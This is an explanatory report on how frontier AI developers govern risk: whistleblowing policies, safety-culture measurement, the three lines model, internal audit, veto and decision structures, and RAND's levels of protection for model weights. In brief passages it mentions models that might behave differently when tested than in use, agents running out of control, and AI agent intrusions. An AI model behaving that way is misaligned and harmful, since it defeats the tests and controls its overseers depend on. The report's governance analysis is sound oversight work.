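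In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, expands the text from three pages to thirteen. It covers employees, contractors and interns, who may report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including a failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague who has spoken up, and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

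The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Germany, campaigns for developers to publish their policies on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive in the industry. Anthropic had by then published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

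Many employees seem to know little about their company's channels for reporting concerns. In interviews that campaigners describe in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, current and former insiders often did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was "not well-informed" about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected subtle consequences for using them, though not dismissal. The campaigners give no figures, and people who agree to such interviews may be unusually dissatisfied. Still, both accounts suggest why employees might not use even a well-written policy.

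Two statistics from outside the AI industry show why internal channels matter. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting wrongdoing had first tried to resolve it internally, according to the same call. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation. The figure does not establish this, because if most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporting even if it is no riskier.

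### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also discourage criticism through its contracts. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, in order to keep vested equity, which they had already earned. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had to back down from the threat to take back equity.

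In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees, joined by one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, published a letter asking AI companies to support open criticism. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

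OpenAI opened its anonymous reporting line the month before the dispute became public. For a time, staff could report a danger in confidence but could lose a large sum if they criticised the company after leaving. Few people are likely to trust a reporting line under those terms, even if conscientious staff run it.

OpenAI's current policy only partly meets the letter's demands. The company protects people who report to regulators, the police or Congress, but it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In an appendix for the European Union, it recognises that the law there protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance when an earlier report has not led to action in time. Elsewhere, an employee who takes confidential safety information to a newspaper cannot rely on the policy for protection.

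There is a case for OpenAI's position, because a leak may reveal details of a weakness before the company can fix it, or help a competitor, while a regulator can examine secret material without publishing it. The signatories wanted public disclosure only as a last resort, but someone still has to judge when that point has been reached. Regulators are an adequate alternative only if they have the power and expertise to act. California and the EU have begun to add legal protection for whistleblowers (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

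### What happens to a report

OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator without a conflict of interest and give an update within 30 days. It may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after some cases, including those about retaliation, to check for reprisals.

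When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends but sets no deadline, as it lists the 2-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct reports. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so a report of a missed test could follow either process, depending on whether someone skipped the test deliberately.

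The rationale for the softer procedure is that safety concerns often involve uncertain technical judgements, and an investigation designed to find a guilty person could discourage colleagues from discussing them openly. But the reviewers ask whether the right people made the decision. That is easier to answer than whether the decision was correct, and even a well-informed executive can decide recklessly.

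AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI still does not explain how independent the compliance team is from lawyers and executives, offer an appeal, or publish any measure of how well the system works. Under the 2024 policy, reports went through the legal team, whose job was also to defend the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* added that most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose large future payouts if dismissed.

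A person who receives staff concerns is of limited use without the power to act on them. Kroll and colleagues argue that it is important for an organisation to agree beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, because otherwise the person who raises it must win the whole argument again under deadline pressure. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

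Staff also need to hear what came of earlier reports. The UK National Audit Office's *Whistleblowing in the civil service* (2024) advises organisations to tell people how whistleblowers have helped. An AI developer could do this without naming anyone, for example by telling staff that a report had led it to repeat a test or delay a release.

### Measuring a security culture

Staff surveys are the simplest way to measure culture. They can show whether people know the reporting channels and would feel safe using them, but not whether they would report anything. They also miss employees who have already left, perhaps because nobody listened. A company-wide average can hide one team that is afraid to speak up. In NHS Shetland's *Whistleblowing correspondence from the Cabinet Secretary for Health and Social Care*, Scotland's health secretary asked how the health board used survey data to find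 "hotspots" where staff felt unsafe speaking up. In a small AI safety team, however, breaking down results by team could reveal who gave which answer.

Measuring behaviour avoids relying on what people say about themselves. A company can count clicks on simulated phishing emails, breaches of access rules or reports from staff, but these counts can be misleading. In the hospital trial, click rates varied so much between emails that a department could appear to improve because it received emails that were easier to recognise as phishing. A fall in reports could mean that there were fewer problems or that staff had become afraid to mention them.

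In the nuclear industry, an organisation using the International Atomic Energy Agency's self-assessment method surveys and interviews its staff, reviews documents and observes people at work. Disagreement between these sources can be informative, as when employees praise a procedure in a survey but ignore it in practice. The method takes much more effort than a questionnaire, and internal assessors may share the habits they ought to question.

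Hospitals measure safety culture for similar reasons. Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2025) presents it to hospital boards as a key metric for detecting early signs of trouble. A hospital can compare its results with records of harm to patients, but severe AI incidents are too rare and too varied for a developer to do the same with much confidence.

### Measure 8.3 of the EU Code

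The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the other frameworks in describing what a good culture would look like. Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that those responsible for systemic risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The measure has seven example indicators:

| Indicator | What a good result can miss |
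|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's framework clearly | Staff may understand the framework and still see leaders favour speed |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Challenges may never change a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Informal pressure may outweigh formal independence |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns | Confident staff may still overlook a danger |
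| Staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | People may use the channels only for minor problems |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Employees may know the policy without trusting it |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information | Subtle retaliation is hard to detect |

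The indicators cover every step from recognising a danger to acting on a report. However, they are only examples joined by "and/or", and the Commission sets no minimum score. A company could emphasise its annual notice and published policy, which are easy to produce, and pay less attention to whether reports lead to changes. Indicators about conduct, such as whether managers act on reports, would be more informative, but they require access to confidential records, which outside raters of companies' risk culture largely lack.

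### Whether a company can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues doubt that any list of practices can amount to a culture. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they criticise engineers for treating culture like an operating system they can install. In their account, culture consists of norms and meanings built up over time within relations of power. It affects which actions people see as legitimate but does not carry them out. For example, an airline can permit a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the rule will work only if the airline accepts that it will sometimes lose time or money as a result.

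For the same reason, a practice can succeed in one company and become a formality in another. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew that the disagreement was not genuine. Detailed records can help investigators trace how a decision was made, but they can also hide a known risk among paperwork. A job title does not give critics the independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions that they need.

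Much of what companies present as culture fits this criticism. OpenAI describes open communication and constructive debate as essential to its culture, but a company can have a reporting line and a written policy whether or not that description is accurate. Phishing training also fits, because it is a widely used product that organisations add to existing systems for little measurable gain.

The exit agreements complicate the argument because OpenAI could remove them without first transforming its culture. Removing them took away a financial reason for silence, even if it could not restore trust by itself. Individual measures can therefore matter a good deal when they change what employees stand to lose by speaking up.

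*Unsafe at any AUC* also describes a promising practice from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an "error budget", an agreed limit on failure over a given period. If a service exceeds it, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but not easily, and they must account for it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues attribute the method's success to leaders committing themselves in advance, which a company can do by adopting a rule.

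Frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds in a similar way, but the incentives are weaker. When an online service fails, the company that owns it loses customers and income, so it has its own reasons to respect the budget. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure to maintain safety must come from outside, for example through regulation.

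The case studies mostly examine organisations that suffered disasters, where investigators looking back can usually find haste, silence and ignored warnings. It is hard to say how much each fault contributed without knowing how many organisations had the same faults and avoided disaster. The case studies are a good reason to examine incentives and authority, but they do not show how much a particular reform would reduce risk.

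### Awareness when specialists disagree

Awareness training depends on the organisation knowing which dangers to teach, but AI specialists disagree about what those are. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI as a disaster in itself and object to focusing on hypothetical future systems. They would focus on present harms, especially to already marginalised people, and on how those harms arise in real organisations. Most frontier safety frameworks focus on possible catastrophes. Employees could therefore learn to worry about different things depending on which view their training followed.

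Some events, including the intrusions by AI agents in 2026, would concern both sides. In other cases, a developer that teaches staff only its own list of dangers may train them to overlook any others, but teaching them every possible danger doesn't help them decide what to report.

A realistic aim is for staff to know what the company has promised, what evidence it relies on, who decides and what would change the decision. They cannot all be expected to hold the same estimate of the risk. This shared knowledge makes many concerns easier to handle. For example, a reviewer can check whether a team ran the tests its framework required without deciding how dangerous the model is.

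Whether those tests were good enough is a matter of judgement. Kroll and colleagues suggest using an assurance case, a document in which an organisation makes a limited claim about a system's safety and gives the evidence for it. The organisation can also specify who may challenge the claim and who rules on the challenge. Specialists may still disagree, but their colleagues can see where they differ and revisit the decision when new evidence arrives.

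OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements" and may not be resolved to an employee's satisfaction. It asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This is sensible advice for most workplace disputes, but it is less helpful when everyone in the debate shares the same mistaken assumption, because the decision may then appear to meet all three conditions.

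## Who is responsible inside the company

An employee who reports a danger has to reach someone who can act on it, so the OECD's principle that every participant is responsible for security has a weakness inside a company. If everyone is responsible for a model's safety, each person can reasonably assume that a colleague is handling a particular danger, and nobody in particular has to answer for an accident.

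### The problem of many hands

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever holds the highest office, which is unfair if that person could not have known about the harm, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets the individuals in it escape responsibility. He preferred to judge officials by what each had personally contributed, allowing for ignorance and compulsion.

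In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where large teams build systems from parts that other people wrote. She added that people tend to treat bugs as unavoidable and to blame the computer for human mistakes. Both excuses are easier to make about a machine-learning system, because no programmer wrote a rule that explains its harmful behaviour.

Suppose a model gives a user effective help with a weapon. One team chose the training data, another tested the model, a third built the filter around it, and an executive approved the release after reading a two-page summary. The testers worked to a deadline they did not set. The filter team relied on the testers' results, and the executive relied on both teams. Each can truthfully say their own part was reasonable.

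A company cannot settle every question of blame in advance, but it can decide who has which task. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how gaps arise when it does not: nobody may be in charge of a risk, two teams may each believe the other is dealing with it, or the person in charge may lack the expertise, information or time to manage it. Naming someone closes the gap in the first two cases but not in the third, where someone is already in charge.

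### Owning a risk and stopping a decision

A risk owner is the named person who answers for a particular risk and has the authority to act on it. The role combines the two because an owner without authority can only take the blame, and someone with authority who does not have to answer for the risk can ignore it with little personal consequence.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. For example, an executive may be accountable to a board because the directors can dismiss her. Accountability mostly comes after the decision, so it does not by itself prevent a bad one.

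Someone with a veto can block a launch but cannot necessarily choose what happens instead. An adviser can only recommend, while someone with the power to overrule can replace a decision with a different one. The strength of a veto depends on the rules about who can lift it, and if the chief executive can do so immediately, the veto amounts to a strong recommendation.

### The three lines model

The best-known way of dividing these duties is the three lines model, formerly the "three lines of defence". It separates the people who take a risk, those who advise on and challenge their work, and those who audit both groups. Its origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of respondents who knew the model said their organisation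 followed it. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked out how AI developers could apply it.

The first line consists of the people who build and sell the models. They also manage the resulting risks because they are closest to them. In a research company, the head of each project would be responsible for its risks, and an executive such as the chief scientific officer would have overall responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting overall responsibility between executives because that can dilute it. Operational managers are not meant to be independent of the business. This is also a weakness because, as critics of the model point out, managers have historically had incentives to choose profit over lower risk.

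The second line consists mainly of risk management, legal and compliance staff, who help and challenge the operational managers. They might draft a testing procedure, train researchers to use it and count how often teams skip it. A chief risk officer would be the single person accountable for the process. These staff need independence from the commercial decisions they examine. A legal team that makes such decisions belongs with the operational managers.

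Risk staff can fail by working so closely with product teams that they adopt those teams' attitudes. They may also lack the skill to challenge technical claims, or not realise that product teams are choosing what to show them. These problems could be severe at an AI developer, since the people who trained a model usually know most about it. Technical safety teams are obvious candidates for the risk role, but they may not want it. According to Schuett, they rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would generally avoid giving them the role.

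Internal auditors are the third line. They check the work of operational managers and risk staff, and report to the board of directors. They must be independent of all management, including the chief risk officer. In other industries, people often complain that auditors intervene too late or side with the managers they are supposed to check.

Critics also say the model gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya as saying that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". On this view, the model can recreate the problem it is meant to solve, because each line may be less careful if it expects another to catch mistakes. The danger is greatest when all three lines do roughly the same review, and smaller when they answer separate questions, such as how to reduce the risk, whether the estimate of it is sound and whether the whole process works.

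Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The studies he cites concern only internal audit, and one surveyed just 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall. Banks that used the model still had scandals, but they may have applied it badly. Companies cannot easily run controlled trials of their own structure, so the case for the model rests mostly on its plausibility.

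### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a permanent audit team that reports to the board, rather than occasional checks that a company runs on itself. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate.

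OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows why directors might want their own source of information. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reportedly believed that he had withheld important information. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

Much of the auditors' work would concern tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer may never have tested for a particular ability, and lab results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The people who test a model often also built it, so they have reasons to play down a bad result. Most tests also show only what a model does, not why, so their results would be misleading if the model could behave differently under test. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests and sit in on discussions of the results.

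They could also check whether the company follows its own frontier safety framework. Pausing development is extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the existing safeguards are good enough. Someone who attends the meetings and reads the drafts is more likely to notice this than a director who sees only the conclusion.

One objection to audits is that they cause delay. OpenAI spent six months assessing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett estimates that auditors who found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. He replies that a delay might also benefit the company, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because a factual error in a demonstration is an ordinary product failure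 that an audit of severe risks might easily have missed. The better reply is that a serious flaw in the safety tests is a good reason for delay even if the company loses money.

Managers may also capture the auditors through informal influence. Schuett acknowledges this risk and recommends using outside reviewers as well. Qualified staff are also hard to find, because few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

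*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things internal auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and protection of the weights) and the governance that authorises its use. Audits of the model give the most direct information about dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its restrictions. Audits of governance last longer and cost less. They could reveal, for example, that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a release. These comparisons are judgements, and the researchers did not measure the costs at any developer.

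The usual yearly review schedule would be too slow for AI models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a year could include three releases. They suggest reviewing different subjects at different frequencies, including rapid reviews at short notice.

Auditors also need sensitive material to do the job properly, and everyone with access adds to the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access their work requires. This would also help with the skills shortage, although the specialists might hesitate to criticise a company that could hire them again.

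When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit function, though large parent companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft had general ones. The internal checking team that signatories of the White House Accord promised in 2026 would do some of the work of an internal audit function.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree, under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and to describe the allocation in their frameworks. Measure 8.1 lists four kinds of responsibility and provides a template for allocating them.

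| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with operational managers below them |
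| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work, including by assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or other independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The arrangement closely follows the three lines model and uses the phrase "cascading responsibility structure", which Schuett had used in 2022. A company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Other companies may divide the work differently to suit their structure. Small and medium-sized companies have lighter versions, such as one director instead of a committee.

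The only strict separation of duties concerns the executive who supports and monitors the risk process, who "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk. The risk owners, by contrast, should be the people who run that business. This keeps responsibility for the risk with those who know the model best and has a colleague with different duties work alongside them.

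This arrangement gives nobody a veto. The risk executive can monitor and the auditor can report, but a signatory can follow the arrangement without giving either of them the power to stop a launch. Other parts of the Code require the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but Commitment 8 does not specify who must approve that decision.

Under Measure 8.2, the board and executives oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is important because testing a large model thoroughly takes many of the same chips that product teams want. A risk officer without a share of those chips has to ask the product teams for access.

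### Offices and boards at five developers

Developers have created many offices and committees for these tasks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that their published frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Anthropic has the most distinctive arrangement. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy and received reports, including anonymous ones, that the company had broken it. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had adequate safeguards, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove some of its directors.

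In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer. He understood the models, but if a chief science officer is responsible for research, he would both help create the risk and monitor how the company handles it. The arrangement that the EU Code offers as a model separates those two roles.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in early 2026 around Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This check is well placed, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to accept the argument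 that "others are doing it anyway".

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each veto big advances in capability. He notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to governance and review.

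The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the report's risk assessments. A model may well find errors that people missed, but a person still has to sign the assessment. The model cannot be accountable for it because nobody can demand that a model bear the consequences.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. A company with several veto points can stop more easily than it can resume, because a single refusal is enough to stop. Resuming will show more about how the offices work, since every holder of a veto will then have to agree or give way.

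OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different departments advises whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. According to a passage METR quotes, the group also reviews and approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

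Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for responding to a dangerous capability goes to a suitable corporate body for approval, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The wording leaves it unclear which body decides in a given case. The company published a third version of the framework later in 2025.

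Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the test results with a recommendation from the staff who assessed the model. The company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also apply. Delegation makes sense in a very large company, but a less senior delegate may find it harder to refuse a powerful product team.

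G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board in its framework of the same month. The members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product, which gives the board some distance from sales, but it is still a committee of employees, not a board of directors.

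| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific override; board and Trust informed first |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Staff who prepare the Risk Report | Chief executive and chief science officer, on Zvi's reading | Board and Trust, whose approval is necessary in cases of marginal risk |
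| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more corporate councils | Nobody named |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight |
| G42, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Frontier AI Governance Board | Nobody named |

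Directors can in practice overrule any executive they can dismiss, even if the company's framework does not say so. But they first have to learn of a decision that may need overruling. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive helps make safety decisions and is also responsible for the company's growth, so the board's ability to step in depends largely on whether it receives the staff's original findings or only the chief executive's account of them.

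### A warning two weeks before launch

A hypothetical case shows why the allocation of responsibility matters. A developer treats a score of 50 per cent on a set of biology tasks as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Its new model scored 35 per cent in early tests. Two weeks before launch, a tester gives the model better instructions and the score rises to 55 per cent. The result may be a fluke, or the earlier tests may have underestimated the model.

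| Task | One executive holds several roles | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the result | The tester, to the head of research | The tester, to the head of research and the chief risk officer at the same time |
| Judges what it means | The head of research | The head of research proposes an interpretation and the chief risk officer challenges it |
| May stop the launch | The head of research | The chief risk officer, by placing a hold |
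| Decides whether to launch | The head of research, who also runs the safety framework | The chief executive, once the hold is lifted |
| Can overrule | The chief executive, if someone tells her | A board committee, which alone can lift the hold against the risk officer's wishes |
| Checks afterwards | The head of research's own staff | Internal audit, which reports to the board |

In the first arrangement, the head of research might decide that no real user would write such elaborate instructions. He orders a repeat of the test with the old instructions, gets 36 per cent and launches on time. The board hears that the model passed its tests. He could do all this without lying or even doubting himself, because he has worked on the model for a year and has good reasons to think it safe. Nobody else is in a position to ask why the repeat left out the instructions that produced the warning.

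If the roles are separate, the head of research can make the same argument, but he has to persuade someone who is not responsible for the launch. The hold also changes what happens while the evidence is unclear. Under a single executive, the launch goes ahead unless the tester wins the argument, whereas a hold delays it until the head of research wins it or the board committee takes responsibility for proceeding.

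A company could formally adopt this second arrangement and still work like the first. A chief risk officer who reports to the head of research, or who loses a bonus when the launch is delayed, may never use the hold. The tester also needs the right to send the raw result directly to both the head of research and the risk officer. If the result goes through the head of research first, the risk officer may receive a finding that already looks settled.

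### Speed and technical knowledge

Many engineers would object that separation slows decisions and moves them away from the people who understand the model. They have a point about speed. If major models appear every 110 days, a two-week hold takes up about an eighth of the interval, and a competitor may launch in the meantime. If the warning that prompted the hold was false, the company gains nothing from the delay.

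A company can keep the hold and still limit the delay it causes. It might allow five working days to repeat the test and keep a board committee on call to settle disputes. Holds could apply only to results near a capability threshold, leaving minor product changes to ordinary managers. Audits after a launch do not delay it, though they may come too late to prevent harm. During an attack, or when an agent is out of control, one person on duty should be able to shut a system down at once and explain later, because acting quickly is usually also the cautious choice in these cases.

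The argument from knowledge is harder to answer, because someone outside the research team may misread a test, stop a safe model or, perhaps worse, miss a danger that the researchers would have recognised. This is a good reason to leave risk ownership with research and product executives, as the EU Code's model arrangement does. It is also a reason to employ people in the risk team who can run the tests themselves, since a risk officer who can only read slides has little basis for using their veto.

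The head of research is the best person to estimate whether the 55 per cent score is real. But his expertise gives him no special claim to judge whether a one-in-five chance that it is real justifies a delay, because that depends on how much danger other people should bear from the model. He also has more to lose from a delay than almost anyone else in the company.

Schuett argues that for catastrophic risks a company should prefer some duplicated work to a gap in coverage. This is sensible for testing, where a second team may find what the first missed, but more doubtful for decisions, since requiring six committees to approve a launch brings back the problem of many hands. A developer can let many people test and advise while keeping one owner, one person who can place a hold and one body that can lift it.

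No one knows how often such a hold would stop a safe model, but a developer could measure its own rate by recording who placed each hold, who lifted it and what later tests showed. If nearly all the holds were false alarms, the developer would have grounds to change the threshold or the test. A company that had placed no holds over several launches would need to ask whether its models had been safe or its risk officer had been unwilling to place one.

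## Risk assessment for stolen models and for model behaviour

A risk officer needs an estimate of the danger before deciding whether to hold back a launch. Traditional risk assessment puts numbers on the probability of a harmful event and its severity. A developer can produce rough but usable numbers for the theft of model weights, because it knows what it is protecting and roughly who might want it. The method works badly for harmful behaviour by the model itself, so developers rely on substitutes. Each substitute has its own assumptions, and several of those assumptions looked weaker by the end of 2026.

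### Five levels of protection against theft

Several developers describe their protection of model weights using a scale devised by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class.

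| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
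| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

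The large size of model weights makes them slower to steal than most secrets. A frontier model can take up terabytes, and if a company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy out. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

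RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first version of a standard for data centres at this level. Builders can now work towards a written standard, but RAND expected that some of the necessary changes, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

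The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Records of past attacks cannot resolve this disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ordinary risk assessment therefore works best for threats from weaker attackers.

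### Insiders and stolen secrets

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them mainly by reducing the number of people with access to the weights and requiring everyone else to use the model through software that doesn't let them copy it. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

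Companies may fall well short of these recommendations. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. One speaker's remark is weak evidence, but a company that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and a copy was circulating online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks appear to have come from people outside the companies who had legitimate access, so an insider programme limited to a developer's staff would have missed them.

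Employees can also take secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, applies the five-level approach to the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. It lists 44 methods of attack and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. Limiting outgoing data would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights, but it would not stop an employee from remembering an idea.

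### What developers promise and claim

Companies differ widely in how much security they promise for model weights in their frontier safety frameworks, and when it will apply. The table uses the policy excerpts METR collected in December 2025 and, for Anthropic, the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer | When the promise applies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or harmful manipulation | Level 2, in line with RAND |
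| Google DeepMind | The model greatly speeds up AI research | Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | The model automates AI research | Level 4, which the whole field would have to adopt |
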